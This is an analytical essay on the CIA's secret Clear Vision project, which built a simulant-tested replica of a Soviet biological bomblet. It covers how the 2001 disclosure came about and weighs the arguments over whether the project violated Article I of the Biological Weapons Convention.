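# The CIA's Clear Vision project and the Biological Weapons Convention

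## What the CIA built and how the project became known

Clear Vision was a secret project in which the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built and tested a replica of a Soviet-designed biological bomblet, one of many small bombs released by a larger bomb or warhead. The work ran from about 1997 to 2000, and the CIA used only simulants, which are harmless substitutes for dangerous biological agents. US officials disagreed over whether building such a device broke the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. The public first learned of the disagreement on 4 September 2001, when the *New York Times* published *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), which described the project.

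### The American renunciation, the treaty and the Soviet programme

The United States once had a large biological arsenal. President Richard Nixon ordered a review of it soon after taking office in 1969, and on 25 November he renounced all methods of biological warfare. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms make. The biologist Matthew Meselson explained the decision in *Bioterror* (2001) by noting that American weapons work was pioneering a technology that other states could copy with relative ease, so the programme risked creating new threats to the country without a compensating benefit. The government then destroyed its stocks, which included about 100,000 munitions filled with agents or simulants.

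Nixon's order allowed some study of the weapons he had given up. The order, National Security Decision Memorandum 35, limited American work to research and development for defence, such as immunisation and safety measures. Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* draws attention to the next sentence, under which the limit "does not preclude research into the offensive aspects of bacteriological/biological agents" where a defence requires it. That sentence mentions agents but not munitions, and it predates the treaty by more than two years.

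The BWC followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Under Article I, each member undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two categories of items. Article I(1) covers germs and toxins, but only where their types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore keep a small amount of a dangerous germ to test a vaccine. Article I(2) covers "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" that are "designed to use" those germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The legal argument over Clear Vision arose because only the first clause makes an allowance for protective purposes and only the second uses the word "hostile".

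Neither clause mentions research. A British draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing the forbidden agents and weapons, but, as Leitenberg noted, the American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text left the word out. The treaty also does not define defensive work or provide a system for checking whether members comply.

The Soviet Union joined the BWC but violated it. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the Soviet leadership decided in about 1972 to start a second, more ambitious weapons programme using new genetic engineering techniques. President Boris Yeltsin ordered it ended some months after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and in 1992 he publicly admitted that it had violated the treaty. Russian officials have since gone back to calling the programme defensive. The official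 papers remain classified, and most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from scientists in its civilian branch, Biopreparat, some of whom defected.

These disclosures exposed a gap in American intelligence. Miller and colleagues wrote that the United States spent billions of dollars a year assessing enemy forces and defending against bullets, tanks and jet fighters, but knew relatively little about how biological weapons worked because it had given them up so long before.

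### The search for a bomblet and the decision to build one

In the mid-1990s the CIA and other intelligence agencies stepped up their study of biological programmes abroad, chiefly in the former Soviet Union, Iran, Iraq and Libya. At first they concentrated on the germs an enemy might use. In 1997 the CIA began Clear Vision, which turned to the systems that would deliver them. Intelligence officials told Miller and colleagues that the project's leader was Gene Johnson, a senior CIA scientist with long experience of some of the world's deadliest viruses. Johnson wanted to know how much damage the Soviet bomblets could do.

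The CIA first asked its spies to find or buy a real Soviet bomblet, but they failed. The agency was also interested in the bomblets because it had reports that at least one country was trying to buy them. In the published account, officials did not name the country or report a completed sale. The CIA's failure to find a bomblet for sale could equally mean that there was no market or that its spies could not reach it.

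The agency had no original to examine, so it approved a proposal to build a replica. It then ran two sets of tests at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a military contractor with a laboratory at West Jefferson, Ohio. The tests measured how the device dispersed its contents and how it performed in different atmospheric conditions. Intelligence officials said the replica lacked a fuse and other parts that a working bomb would need. They called it a "portion" of a bomb and insisted that nobody could have used it as a weapon.

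### The reviews inside the government

Officials examined the legality of the project at least three times, and Miller and colleagues reported the outcome of each review.

The CIA's lawyers conducted the first review when the agency took up the proposal for a replica. They concluded that the treaty permitted the work because its purpose was defensive.

The White House learned of Clear Vision only after the project was under way, and some of President Bill Clinton's aides doubted that its benefits justified its risks. A joint assessment by several departments, led by a White House lawyer, then found no violation of the treaty, and the work continued. Miller and colleagues did not name the lawyer or the departments, or say when the assessment took place.

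A third round began after the tests ended in 2000, and this time the participants reached no consensus. A State Department official argued that the treaty banned even a partial model of a biological bomb, while the CIA maintained that it had the legal authority to run such tests. Intelligence officials said the agency was ready to reopen the question of how to interpret the treaty, but it closed Clear Vision in the last year of the Clinton administration. The published account gives no reason for the closure, so it is unclear whether the objections led to it or the project had finished its work.

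Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, gave a slightly different version in *Defending Against Biodefence* (2003). She wrote that questions about the project came up three times, from different sources, and were never fully resolved, and that the work went ahead on the basis of the CIA lawyers' opinion. She did not mention the joint assessment led from the White House. She cited the *Times* reporters' own book for this passage, so the difference probably reflects what she chose to summarise rather than any separate knowledge of events.

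### The disclosure of September 2001

The *Times* article appeared on 4 September 2001. A book by the same three reporters, *Germs: Biological Weapons and America's Secret War*, came out that autumn and told the story at greater length. Both described Clear Vision alongside two other secret projects. In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small production plant in the Nevada desert from commercially available equipment and ran it with simulants, to learn how easily a terrorist or hostile state could do the same and what signs would reveal such a plant. Project Jefferson was a broader Pentagon effort, under way since 1997. As part of it, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain first made by Russian scientists and test the American vaccine against it.

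The government confirmed the outline within hours. At a Pentagon press conference that day, a reporter asked whether the United States had made bomblets of this type "for experimenting or any other reason". The spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said the matter came under "the Clear Vision program, which is a CIA project", and referred the reporter to the CIA. Her reply is the plainest official acknowledgement of the project by name (U.S. Department of Defense, *News Briefing*, 2001). The CIA's spokesman, Bill Harlow, had already told the *Times* that the agency had done "laboratory or experimental" work to check its intelligence on biological warfare, and that all of it complied with American treaty obligations. RFE/RL (2001) reported the next day that the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, had also acknowledged the research and called it defensive.

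News organisations in many countries picked up the story. The Harvard Sussex Program, an academic group that follows chemical and biological disarmament, recorded in its quarterly bulletin that the revelations had started a public debate about the legal status of such research and who was accountable for it. The entry is in the issue that opens with the editorial *International Criminal Law and Sanctions to Reinforce the BWC* (2001).

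Some arms control specialists asked why the story had not come out sooner. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and site visits to the BWC, and the article appeared about six weeks later. Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigns for biological weapons control, reviewed *Germs* in the *Texas Observer* under the title *Building the Bio-Bombs*. He argued that the reporters had almost certainly learned of the projects before July, and he wondered whether the newspaper had held the story back to promote the book, though he conceded that he could not know. Rosenberg wrote that government officials knew about the coming article as early as May, but she gave no source for the date. If she was right, the reporters had at least part of the story while the protocol was still being negotiated, but that would not show that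 they had enough to print or that they delayed for commercial reasons.

### How good the record is

Almost everything publicly known about Clear Vision comes from officials who spoke anonymously to these three reporters. Statements on the record establish that the project existed, that it belonged to the CIA, that it involved bomblets and that the government considered it lawful. The 1997 start, Johnson's role, the failed search, the two sets of tests, the sequence of reviews and the closure are known only from the anonymous interviews. The reporters' sources, however, included both intelligence officials who defended the project and former Clinton officials who had worried about it, and the two groups do not appear to have disputed the basic sequence of events.

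Later accounts provide less confirmation than their number suggests, because they draw on the *Times* article and the book *Germs*. Meselson and Hammond were reviewing *Germs*, the Harvard Sussex entry summarises the *Times*, and Rosenberg took her account of the CIA project from both. Some details also changed. The "germ bomb" of the *Times* became an "anthrax bomb" in the Harvard Sussex entry, and Rosenberg wrote of bomblets in the plural where the newspaper described a single model. No official has stated publicly how many the CIA made. It is also unclear whether the project included the work on modified anthrax. Hammond wrote that the Clear Vision scientists planned to make the modified anthrax as well. According to the *Times*, the CIA drew up such a plan but then hesitated, and the Defense Intelligence Agency took it over in 2001. The CIA may have considered the anthrax work under the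 same code name, or Hammond may have confused two separate projects.

Whether the replica could have worked as a weapon matters for the legal argument, and the evidence comes mainly from intelligence officials, who said that it lacked a fuse and could not have worked. No outside expert has published an examination of it. Two other accounts give the officials' claim some indirect support. The State Department official who opposed the project argued, in the reporters' paraphrase, that even a partial model was illegal, which suggests that opponents also regarded the device as incomplete. Meselson, who had no stake in defending the CIA, called it a "partial recreation", though he was relying on the same reporters.

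The dates also conflict. Miller and colleagues wrote that the project began in 1997, the tests ended in 2000 and the project closed in Clinton's last year. Rosenberg dated it from mid-1999 to early 2001. A closure in the final weeks before Clinton left office on 20 January 2001 would fit both accounts, but the starting dates are harder to reconcile. The earlier one may mark the decision to study delivery systems and the search for a real bomblet, and the later one may mark when discussion of the replica began, but neither source draws that distinction. The dates from 1997 to 2000 are better supported because they come from the reporters who interviewed the officials.

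It is also uncertain who in the government knew. Harlow said the CIA had briefed the staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and defence office, and the "appropriate Congressional oversight committees". He gave no dates and named no committees, so it is unclear whether members of Congress heard of the replica before or after the agency built it. Clarke also mentioned congressional briefings, but on the Pentagon's work. Nobody in these accounts directly contradicts Harlow, though Meselson wrote three months later that general information about such projects "ought to be available to Congress and the public", which implies that Congress had not been told enough. Former officials told the *Times* that Clinton never received a briefing on the programmes, but his staff could still have received one.

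Rosenberg made a more serious allegation about a different project. She reported that all three disclosed projects had predecessors that were still secret, the most notable being a Defense Department effort that produced hundreds of bomblets at the Army's Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland in the late 1990s. If that is true, Clear Vision was neither the first nor the largest American project of its kind since the treaty took effect, and hundreds of bomblets would be much harder to explain as the study of a sample. But the report remains unconfirmed. It rests on one person, whom Rosenberg described only as "a knowledgeable source", and she offered no document and pointed to nobody who had raised legal concerns about the work at the time. As supporting evidence, she noted that Edgewood also took part in a separate Department of Energy project on aerosols, but this shows only that the arsenal worked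 in a related field. When Clarke answered the question about bomblets, she mentioned only the CIA. That is weak evidence against the claim, since she was speaking off the cuff and admitted several times that day that she had reached the limits of her knowledge.

Documents could settle many of these points, but no declassified CIA file, test report or legal opinion on Clear Vision appears to have come out since 2001. By contrast, most of the papers behind Nixon's 1969 decision are open to researchers in the National Archives and his presidential library. The most useful missing papers would be the CIA lawyers' opinion and the joint assessment led from the White House. Both reviews ended in approval, but the public has never seen how either dealt with the words "designed to use" in Article I(2).

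## The case that the project was lawful threat assessment

With both legal opinions still secret, outsiders have to reconstruct the defence of Clear Vision from a few sentences that officials gave to reporters. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

1. The BWC allows its members to prepare defences against biological weapons.
2. A government cannot prepare a sound defence without knowing what an enemy's weapon can do.
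3. The CIA built the replica to measure what the Soviet bomblet could do, and had no plan to attack anyone with it.
4. Article I(2) bans devices "designed to use" germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and a device that a state makes only for measurement has no such purpose.
5. The replica therefore fell outside the ban.

The fourth step is the purpose reading of Article I(2), under which the clause bans a device only if the state makes it for hostile use. Most of the legal dispute is about this step. The main critics' legal objection is that "designed" describes how a device is built, whatever the reason for building it. They did not accuse the CIA of planning to use the replica as a weapon. They also doubted that the tests helped American defences, but that is a question of fact, not law.

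Members of the BWC also promise not to "acquire or retain" the banned items. If motive is irrelevant, as the strict reading holds, the CIA's first plan, to buy a real Soviet bomblet, would have broken the treaty too, and an army that captured one could not keep it for study. Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, favours the strict reading and accepts this result. He finds no exception even for a museum run by a member state. Defenders can reply that the negotiators probably did not want to stop a country from examining a weapon that threatened it. That argument supports studying an existing bomblet more strongly than making a new one.

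### What officials said in the project's defence

The lawyers' reported reasoning rests only on the project's defensive purpose. Intelligence officials told Miller and colleagues that lawyers at the agency and the White House had both found the work defensive "and therefore allowed". This account is second-hand and comes from people who supported the project. Some supporters were uneasy, and one senior official who had been briefed recalled that the work "was pressing how far you go before you do something illegal or immoral".

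The CIA's lawyers were also not the government's usual authority on treaties. Scowcroft noted in a 1975 memorandum to President Gerald Ford, *United States Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention*, that the State Department's Legal Office "is responsible for interpreting U.S. treaty obligations". By that standard, the joint assessment carries more weight than the CIA's own opinion because several departments took part, though it is unclear whether the State Department was one of them. The official who later objected was from the State Department, but the published account does not identify the office.

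Three statements from September 2001 apply to Clear Vision directly or by clear implication. Bill Harlow, speaking for the CIA, called its work "entirely appropriate, necessary" and consistent with the treaty. He gave no legal reason, and his remarks quoted in the *Times* did not mention a bomblet. An anonymous senior Bush administration official called all the projects in the *Times* article "fully consistent" with the treaty. Another anonymous official said that the treaty allowed research on microbes and germ munitions for "protective or defensive purposes".

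The last of these is the closest any official came to stating the purpose reading in public. It also shows the main difficulty with that reading, because the official took an allowance that the treaty makes only for germs and toxins and applied it to munitions.

Officials' on-camera statements were about American biodefence in general or about other projects. Victoria Clarke said at the Pentagon that "all of the work" complied with the treaty, but when a reporter pressed her on the law, she was discussing the plan to reproduce the Russian anthrax strain. According to the U.S. Department of Defense transcript, she said that the BWC allows small quantities of a known agent for protective study. That argument relies on Article I(1) and cannot justify a device.

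Ari Fleischer spoke just as broadly. The White House's *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2001) records him describing a programme of "medical countermeasures, detectors and protective systems" and saying it fully complied with the treaty. A replica of a Soviet weapon fits none of those categories. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001) also quotes him calling the programme "purely defensive" that day, but he was talking about vaccines and protective measures.

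The defenders had one notable supporter outside the government, James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC. He told the *Times* that research on microbes or munitions could be justified, depending on the specifics. He thought the secrecy was a mistake and called the research "foolish, but not illegal". His opinion matters because he knew what the negotiators had intended, but it is not decisive, because he was judging several projects at once from the reporters' description. Enemark also cites him, however, for the principle that the negotiators never meant to legitimise building delivery devices for defence.

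### The 1969 directive and the missing ban on research

Defenders can also cite documents much older than the project, beginning with Nixon's directive, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The memorandum does not rule out research into "those offensive aspects" that are "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required". In it, Nixon also told the Director of Central Intelligence to keep watching other states' biological warfare capabilities. The CIA therefore had both a standing order to study foreign programmes and a presidential policy that accepted some offensive research as part of defence.

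The policy study behind the directive supports the same point. Leitenberg quotes its conclusion that even a purely defensive programme "would require some offensive R&D". But according to the study, a defensive programme would concentrate on basic and exploratory research, warning devices and medical treatment, while an offensive one would concentrate on mass production and weaponization (turning an agent into a usable weapon). Clear Vision involved no mass production and no live agent, but building a device to disperse a simulant is closer to weaponization than to medical treatment.

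NSDM 35 is also of limited value to the defenders because it predates the treaty, and so cannot show what the words of Article I mean, and because it covers only research into agents. Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), adds that it never specified which types of research defence could justify. The directive shows that the American government had long thought some offensive study necessary, but not that such study could include building a munition.

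The negotiating history gives defenders an argument more closely tied to the treaty. Britain's draft of July 1969 included a ban on research that the final text omits. An earlier British working paper, which Leitenberg also quotes, had proposed that the ban cover "both microbiological agents and ancillary equipment" and that research be open to international investigation. Defenders can therefore argue that the negotiators deliberately left out a proposed ban on weapons research, including research on equipment, and that the treaty did not forbid Clear Vision if it was research.

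The treaty bans development and production, so the argument fails if building the replica counts as either. Leitenberg points out that no internationally accepted definition separates research from development, which gives a defender some basis for calling the work research. It is harder to argue that the CIA did not "produce" or "otherwise acquire" the replica, since by the end of the project the agency possessed an object that had not existed before. In his directive, Nixon associated the United States with the "principles and objectives" of the version of the draft that Britain presented in August 1969, but left its specific provisions for later advice. The directive therefore does not show whether he accepted or rejected a research ban.

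Leitenberg also writes that the United States considers it permissible to develop a single munition to test it for defensive purposes. If that was settled policy before 1997, it would considerably strengthen the defenders' case. But he wrote after the 2001 disclosures and cites no earlier document for the view, so he may be describing the position the government took on Clear Vision.

### The Scowcroft memorandum

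On 23 December 1975, after the BWC took effect, Brent Scowcroft, Ford's national security adviser, sent the heads of departments and agencies a memorandum about complying with it. *Preventing the Hostile Use of Biotechnology* (2002), an editorial by the Harvard Sussex Program, reprints the memorandum in full. The memorandum let agencies keep biological agents and toxins for only seven kinds of activity, including medical research, agriculture, teaching and the detection of other countries' weapons work. The most relevant item, on protection against exposure to agents, includes "vulnerability studies" and the testing of equipment such as masks, filters and detectors.

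Tucker reads this list as authorising vulnerability studies but not the creation of new pathogens or weaponization techniques for threat assessment. He concludes that the secret studies of the late 1990s, including Clear Vision, clearly exceeded its limits. The Harvard Sussex editorial makes a similar charge about parts of the American programme but does not name Clear Vision.

On the narrow point, a defender can fairly reply that the seven activities are permitted uses of agents and toxins, so the list does not directly govern a replica that the CIA tested with simulants and that never held anthrax. The guidance was also meant to be flexible. Ingersoll observed in the State Department paper that led to it, *United States Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention* (1975), that the treaty did not spell out its "peaceful purposes" and that officials would have to judge types and quantities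 case by case. The memorandum itself allowed changes to the list with the president's approval. No such change for Clear Vision is on the public record, and one seems unlikely if, as former officials said, Clinton was never briefed on the programmes.

The memorandum is less helpful to the defenders on delivery systems, because it lists no permitted uses for them. Scowcroft asked each department to certify that any equipment designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes had been "destroyed or diverted to peaceful purposes". A defender could argue that this wording implies a weapon can have a peaceful purpose, such as measurement. But the instruction dealt with what remained of the old American arsenal, so it does not support building a new device.

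Scowcroft's summary of Article I(2) slightly favours the defenders. He wrote of "weapons or means for delivering such agents for hostile purposes", leaving out "designed to use", which makes the provision sound more like a test of purpose. But he used the treaty's exact words later in the same memorandum, so the shorter phrase was probably just an abbreviation.

### The American criminal statute

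Congress came much closer to writing down the purpose reading when it passed the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (1990) to implement the BWC in American law. The act created Section 175 of Title 18 of the US Code, which makes it a crime to develop, produce or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". The act excludes from that phrase any agent, toxin or delivery system for "prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes".

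This extends the treaty's own allowance for germs and toxins to delivery systems. Under the act's seizure provisions, an owner could defend a delivery system by showing that it had a peaceful purpose and was "of a type and quantity reasonable for that purpose". One replica for a set of measurements would be much easier to defend on that test than a stockpile. *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* in the current U.S. Code also exempts "bona fide research", which the 1990 text did not.

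Enemark thinks the difference in wording between the statute and the treaty "may well have led U.S. officials to believe Project Clear Vision was legitimate". That is a plausible guess, but there is no published account of the lawyers relying on the statute.

Even if they did, the statute could not settle whether the project complied with the treaty. A country cannot escape an international duty by passing a more permissive domestic law, a general rule stated in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Enemark accordingly treats the project as possibly lawful under American law but still outside the limits of the BWC. How far the statute applies to the government is also doubtful. Another Harvard Sussex editorial, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), described American criminal law on biological weapons as applying to individuals and "of dubious applicability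 to acts of state".

The statute is more useful to the defenders as evidence of how the United States understood the treaty. Congress passed it seven years before Clear Vision began, so nobody wrote it to excuse the project, and its declared aim was to carry out the BWC. It shows that American legislators could already imagine a lawful delivery system. But it reflects the view of only one of more than a hundred members, and the legislators may have wanted only to protect scientists from prosecution. The American understanding cannot settle what the treaty means for every member unless the other members shared it.

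### The claim that the device was not a weapon

The CIA had a second defence that does not depend on its motives. Intelligence officials said the replica lacked a fuse and other parts. If so, a defender can accept that Article I(2) bans every biological weapon, whatever its maker's reasons, and still argue that the project was lawful because the CIA did not make one. Similarly, a law against owning any gun, even for display, might not cover someone who owned only a barrel.

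Article I(2) bans "weapons, equipment or means of delivery", so showing that the replica was not a finished weapon deals with only the first of the three. The American act of 1990 also defines a delivery system broadly, as any apparatus or device "specifically designed to deliver or disseminate" a biological agent, and does not require the device to be complete.

The treaty also forbids members to "develop" such items, and people who develop a weapon normally make incomplete versions first. A defender could reply that the CIA was not developing anything because it never meant to finish the replica, but that reply depends on the agency's intentions and so relies again on the purpose reading.

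Rosenberg also doubted the factual claim. She thought CIA officials were "covering all eventualities" when they mentioned the missing fuse. The tests measured how the device spread its contents, she reasoned, so it must have had some way to release them, even without its own fuse. If she was right, the missing fuse shows that soldiers could not have used the replica as it stood, but it does not show that the replica was unable to spread its contents, which is the main job of a biological bomblet. Her argument is an inference from press accounts, and it does not address the other missing parts. Officials never identified those parts, so nobody outside the government can tell how much work it would have taken to turn the replica into a usable weapon.

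## The case that the project broke the treaty

The only specific legal objection reported from inside the government came from the State Department official who opposed even a partial model of a biological bomb. According to Miller and colleagues, the official relied on the treaty's ban on acquiring or developing "weapons", and another official made the same point by saying "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb." Under this strict reading of Article I(2), the maker's motive is irrelevant.

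The State Department official may have been a lawyer. Leitenberg, in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, wrote that the interagency review approved the project over the minority objections of a legal adviser in that department. If he is right, the department that normally interprets American treaties took part in the review, and one of its lawyers disagreed with the outcome. Miller and colleagues placed the official's objection after the tests had ended, but Enemark placed the whole dispute before they began. The adviser may have objected at both stages.

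### The wording of Article I

Enemark makes the most detailed legal argument against the project. He notes that Article I(1) makes an allowance for peaceful purposes, while Article I(2) does not. He argues that diplomats choose treaty language carefully, so a reader has to treat the difference as deliberate.

One could answer that Article I(2) needs no allowance for protective devices, because the words "for hostile purposes" already exclude them from the ban. Enemark replies that the word used is "designed", not "intended". A person might intend to stir paint with a rifle, but the rifle is still designed to fire bullets. He concludes that Article I(2) likewise concerns how an object is engineered, not what its user plans to do with it.

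The example does not settle the question, because the person stirring the paint did not make the rifle, while the CIA did have its replica made and could say that it designed the device to take measurements. A better argument for the strict reading is that the CIA copied a bomblet that Soviet engineers had designed for use in war. The CIA could learn about the Soviet weapon from its tests only if the copy shared the features that made the original a weapon, so the more useful the replica was for measurement, the harder it is to argue that it had a different design.

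Under the strict reading, the words "for hostile purposes" still distinguish weapons from peaceful equipment that also handles germs, such as the chambers laboratories use to test vaccines.

Enemark's argument cannot rest on the English word "designed" alone, because the contrast between "designed" and "intended" is weaker in the French and Spanish texts of the treaty, which have the same authority. Those texts use *destinés* and *destinados*, which usually mean "intended for" or "meant for". But these words can describe an object's function as well as its owner's plans, so they do not establish the purpose reading.

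He finds further support in the preamble, where the members say they are determined "to exclude completely the possibility" of anyone using germs or toxins as weapons. A state that builds a delivery device, even for study, leaves that possibility open. But a state that keeps anthrax to test a vaccine also leaves it open, and Article I(1) allows that. The preamble is a reason to read an unclear clause more strictly, but it does not turn every clause into a total ban.

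Those who read the treaty strictly also have to answer the argument that Clear Vision was only research. Leitenberg finds it plausible that research becomes development once scientists test an agent together with a munition or dispersal device, presumably even if they use a simulant. By that standard, which governments have not adopted, the CIA was developing a device.

### The reason for a total ban on delivery devices

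A rule that ignores motive also applies to people who mean no harm, so it needs a justification. Ruppe (2004), in *Proposed U.S. Biological Research Could Challenge Treaty Restrictions, Experts Charge*, quoted two former officials who gave a justification. James Leonard, the former American negotiator, said that an exception for defensive devices would let countries build the components of an entire weapon in the name of defence. That would make it "virtually impossible" to police the treaty. Article I(1) already allows a state to keep some germs. If it could keep the bomb as well, other governments would have to rely almost entirely on its own account of its motives to judge whether the programme was defensive.

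Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former State Department general counsel, reviewed the negotiating record and concluded that the negotiators feared "breakout", a rapid move from permitted work to a usable arsenal. A state with only a small amount of a germ would need time to produce more, and the delay would give other countries some protection. But if the weapon was already "lying on the shelf", the state would only have to start up its production line.

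One incomplete replica poses less risk of breakout than a stockpile of finished bombs. But the CIA also gained test results and experience of building the device, and both would have made it faster to develop a weapon.

Tucker attributes the same argument to "a number of international legal scholars", citing Ruppe's article. Enemark also cites that article for Leonard's view, so the three accounts are not independent. The critics Ruppe quoted were a diplomat, a former government lawyer, a microbiologist and an arms control analyst.

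Nine non-governmental organisations had made a similar case two years earlier, in November 2002, when they issued a draft code of conduct for biodefence and gave it to the delegates at a BWC conference in Geneva. The sponsors included the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the Sunshine Project and the working group chaired by Rosenberg, who reprinted the code with comments. The code would forbid a state to design, build or possess a biological delivery mechanism suited to hostile use, even for defence. The drafters reasoned that a state under pressure in a war might use such weapons if it had them, even if it had acquired them for another reason. They considered the ban on delivery systems absolute because most systems for hostile use, unlike germs, do not have many peaceful uses.

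The code was not binding on governments, and its sponsors wanted tighter limits on biodefence, but they distinguished what they considered illegal from what they merely opposed. They said that the treaty itself prohibited the delivery devices, whereas creating new germs for threat assessment was contrary to its "spirit and intent".

### American statements from 1989

Critics also argue that the United States once took a stricter view of its obligations, and they cite two statements from 1989. One came from Colonel David Huxsoll, commander of the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, the army's medical laboratory for biological defence. In May he told a Senate committee that creating a weapon would involve work on stability, dissemination and delivery systems, and that these activities "are clearly prohibited by the Biological Weapons Convention". Rosenberg and the 2002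 code's drafters both quoted the passage.

Their shortened quotation omits important context. Leitenberg's longer excerpt shows that Huxsoll was describing what scientists would do "if, however, the goal were to create a weapon", in contrast to producing a vaccine. When the committee's staff questioned him, he also appeared to rely on a programme's intent to tell offensive work from defensive work. The CIA's supporters could therefore quote him too, since the agency's stated goal was to measure a weapon.

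A diagram that Huxsoll gave the committee is better evidence for the critics. It showed defensive and offensive programmes sharing the same early research, then following separate paths to a vaccine and to a weapon. He put "dissemination methods" on the weapon path and marked that work as prohibited. The diagram had no path for dissemination studies with a defensive aim. According to Leitenberg, the Defense Department had to clear the diagram before Huxsoll presented it, so it was more than his personal opinion.

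The Pentagon also stated in a 1989 environmental impact statement, which Rosenberg quotes, that its biological defence programme "does not include the development of any weapons, even defensive ones". The last three words suggest that officials had considered defensive weapons and ruled them out. But the officials were describing the Pentagon's own work. They were not interpreting the treaty, and the statement did not cover the CIA. A year later Congress passed the criminal statute that exempts delivery systems with protective purposes, so American documents of the period support both sides.

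Forrest Russell Frank made an older judgement in his 1974 doctoral thesis on how American officials had made policy on the BWC. Leitenberg quotes a footnote in which Frank classed the development of biological munitions and delivery vehicles as offensive work that a defensive programme could not easily justify. Frank wrote before the treaty took effect and long before Clear Vision, so his view was not a response to the project. However, he was a scholar giving his own view, and he was referring to munitions filled with biological agents, whereas the CIA used a simulant.

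### James Leonard's statements in 2001 and 2004

Both sides can cite Leonard. Miller and colleagues reported that in 2001 he accepted some research on munitions and called the secret American work "foolish, but not illegal". Less than three years later, he defended the strict reading.

In February 2004 George Korch, deputy director of a planned government laboratory called the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, gave a talk on its possible projects. These included altering germs and studying new ways to deliver them. Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel (2004) responded in *Biodefense crossing the line*, which appeared online in May 2004 but belongs to a journal issue dated September 2003. According to Salon's *Crossing the line on bioweapons?* (2004), they warned that the plan for the laboratory might violate the treaty and found it "startling" how far American programmes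 pushed against its prohibitions.

Leonard went further in an interview for Ruppe's June 2004 article, describing the planned work as "so clearly over the edge of what the treaty permits". Maureen McCarthy, a research director at the Department of Homeland Security, had defended the plan with the purpose reading, calling the treaty "intent-based". Leonard replied that the two paragraphs of Article I "are written differently" and that one had to assume there was a reason.

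He was partly judging different facts. In 2001 the reporters described several separate projects to him, and the only one that involved a bomblet had already ended. In 2004 he was judging a permanent programme that might create new germs and new ways to deliver them. The government also appears to have narrowed that programme later. FAS's *NBACC director says they will not create threats at lab* reports that the laboratory's director, Patrick Fitch, promised its research would not "create threats in order to study them".

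Leonard's argument in 2004 was about the treaty's wording, so the different facts do not fully explain the change in his position. If Article I(2) has no exception for defence, it has none for Clear Vision either. His two positions are consistent only if he thought in 2001 that the CIA's replica did not amount to a delivery device, or if by research on munitions he meant work that stopped before anyone built a munition. Otherwise he had changed his mind about the law. Critics can fairly cite him for the strict reading, but in his published remarks to Ruppe he did not withdraw his earlier judgment on the secret projects.

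### Five cases under the two readings

Examples make the practical difference between the readings clearer. In each case below, the government wants only to learn how to protect its people.

| What the government has | Purpose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| A captured bomblet that it keeps for study | Lawful | Unlawful, because the state retains a weapon |
| A bomblet that it buys for study | Lawful | Unlawful, because the state acquires a weapon |
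| A complete replica | Lawful | Unlawful, because the state produces a weapon |
| A replica without a fuse | Lawful | Unlawful if the ban covers incomplete devices, as the State Department official believed |
| A computer model of a bomblet | Lawful | Probably lawful, because there is no physical device |

The readings give the same result only for the computer model, not for the physical objects. Enemark accepts that scientists may lawfully simulate a smallpox attack on a computer, and the same reasoning should apply to a simulated bomblet. The 2002 code may be stricter, since it would also forbid states to "design" delivery mechanisms, and a detailed model could count as a design.

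Both readings have awkward results. Under the purpose reading, a government with good motives may build even a complete weapon. Under the strict reading, keeping a captured bomblet is no different from building one. A compromise that allowed only the study of existing weapons would have little basis in Article I, because the same sentence bans both making and keeping a weapon.

The strict reading would also have ruled out buying a Soviet bomblet, but in the published account nobody objected on legal grounds to the CIA's search for one. The officials who opposed the replica may not have known about the search, or they may not have applied their argument to a purchase.

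Enemark accepts that the strict reading bans even museum pieces. This makes the reading look excessive but does not show that it is wrong. Governments sometimes agree to very broad bans and write in the exceptions they want. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, for example, lets members keep a small number of mines for training in detection and clearance. The BWC's negotiators wrote an exception for germs but not for weapons.

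Article II of the BWC required members to destroy their existing weapons or "divert" them to peaceful purposes, and a disarmed bomblet in a museum display case might count as diverted and so be lawful. But if a curator can make a weapon lawful by removing parts, the CIA can argue that leaving parts out of its replica made it lawful too. Critics would have to answer that the museum's bomblet no longer spreads anything, whereas the CIA built its replica to do so.

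### The rules of treaty interpretation

Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contain the standard rules for resolving such disputes. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. American officials still accept many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Under Article 31, an interpreter gives a treaty's words their ordinary meaning in context, which includes the preamble, and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also considers later practice that shows the members agree on the treaty's meaning. Article 32 lets the interpreter use the negotiating record to confirm the resulting reading, or to settle the meaning if the text is still ambiguous or the reading is manifestly absurd or unreasonable.

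These rules favour the strict reading, though not conclusively. The ordinary meaning of "designed" is open to argument, but the context supports the critics because the negotiators wrote an allowance for peaceful purposes into the clause immediately before. The preamble's stated aim also supports them. Defenders could argue that a ban on studying a captured weapon is unreasonable, which would let them use the negotiating record.

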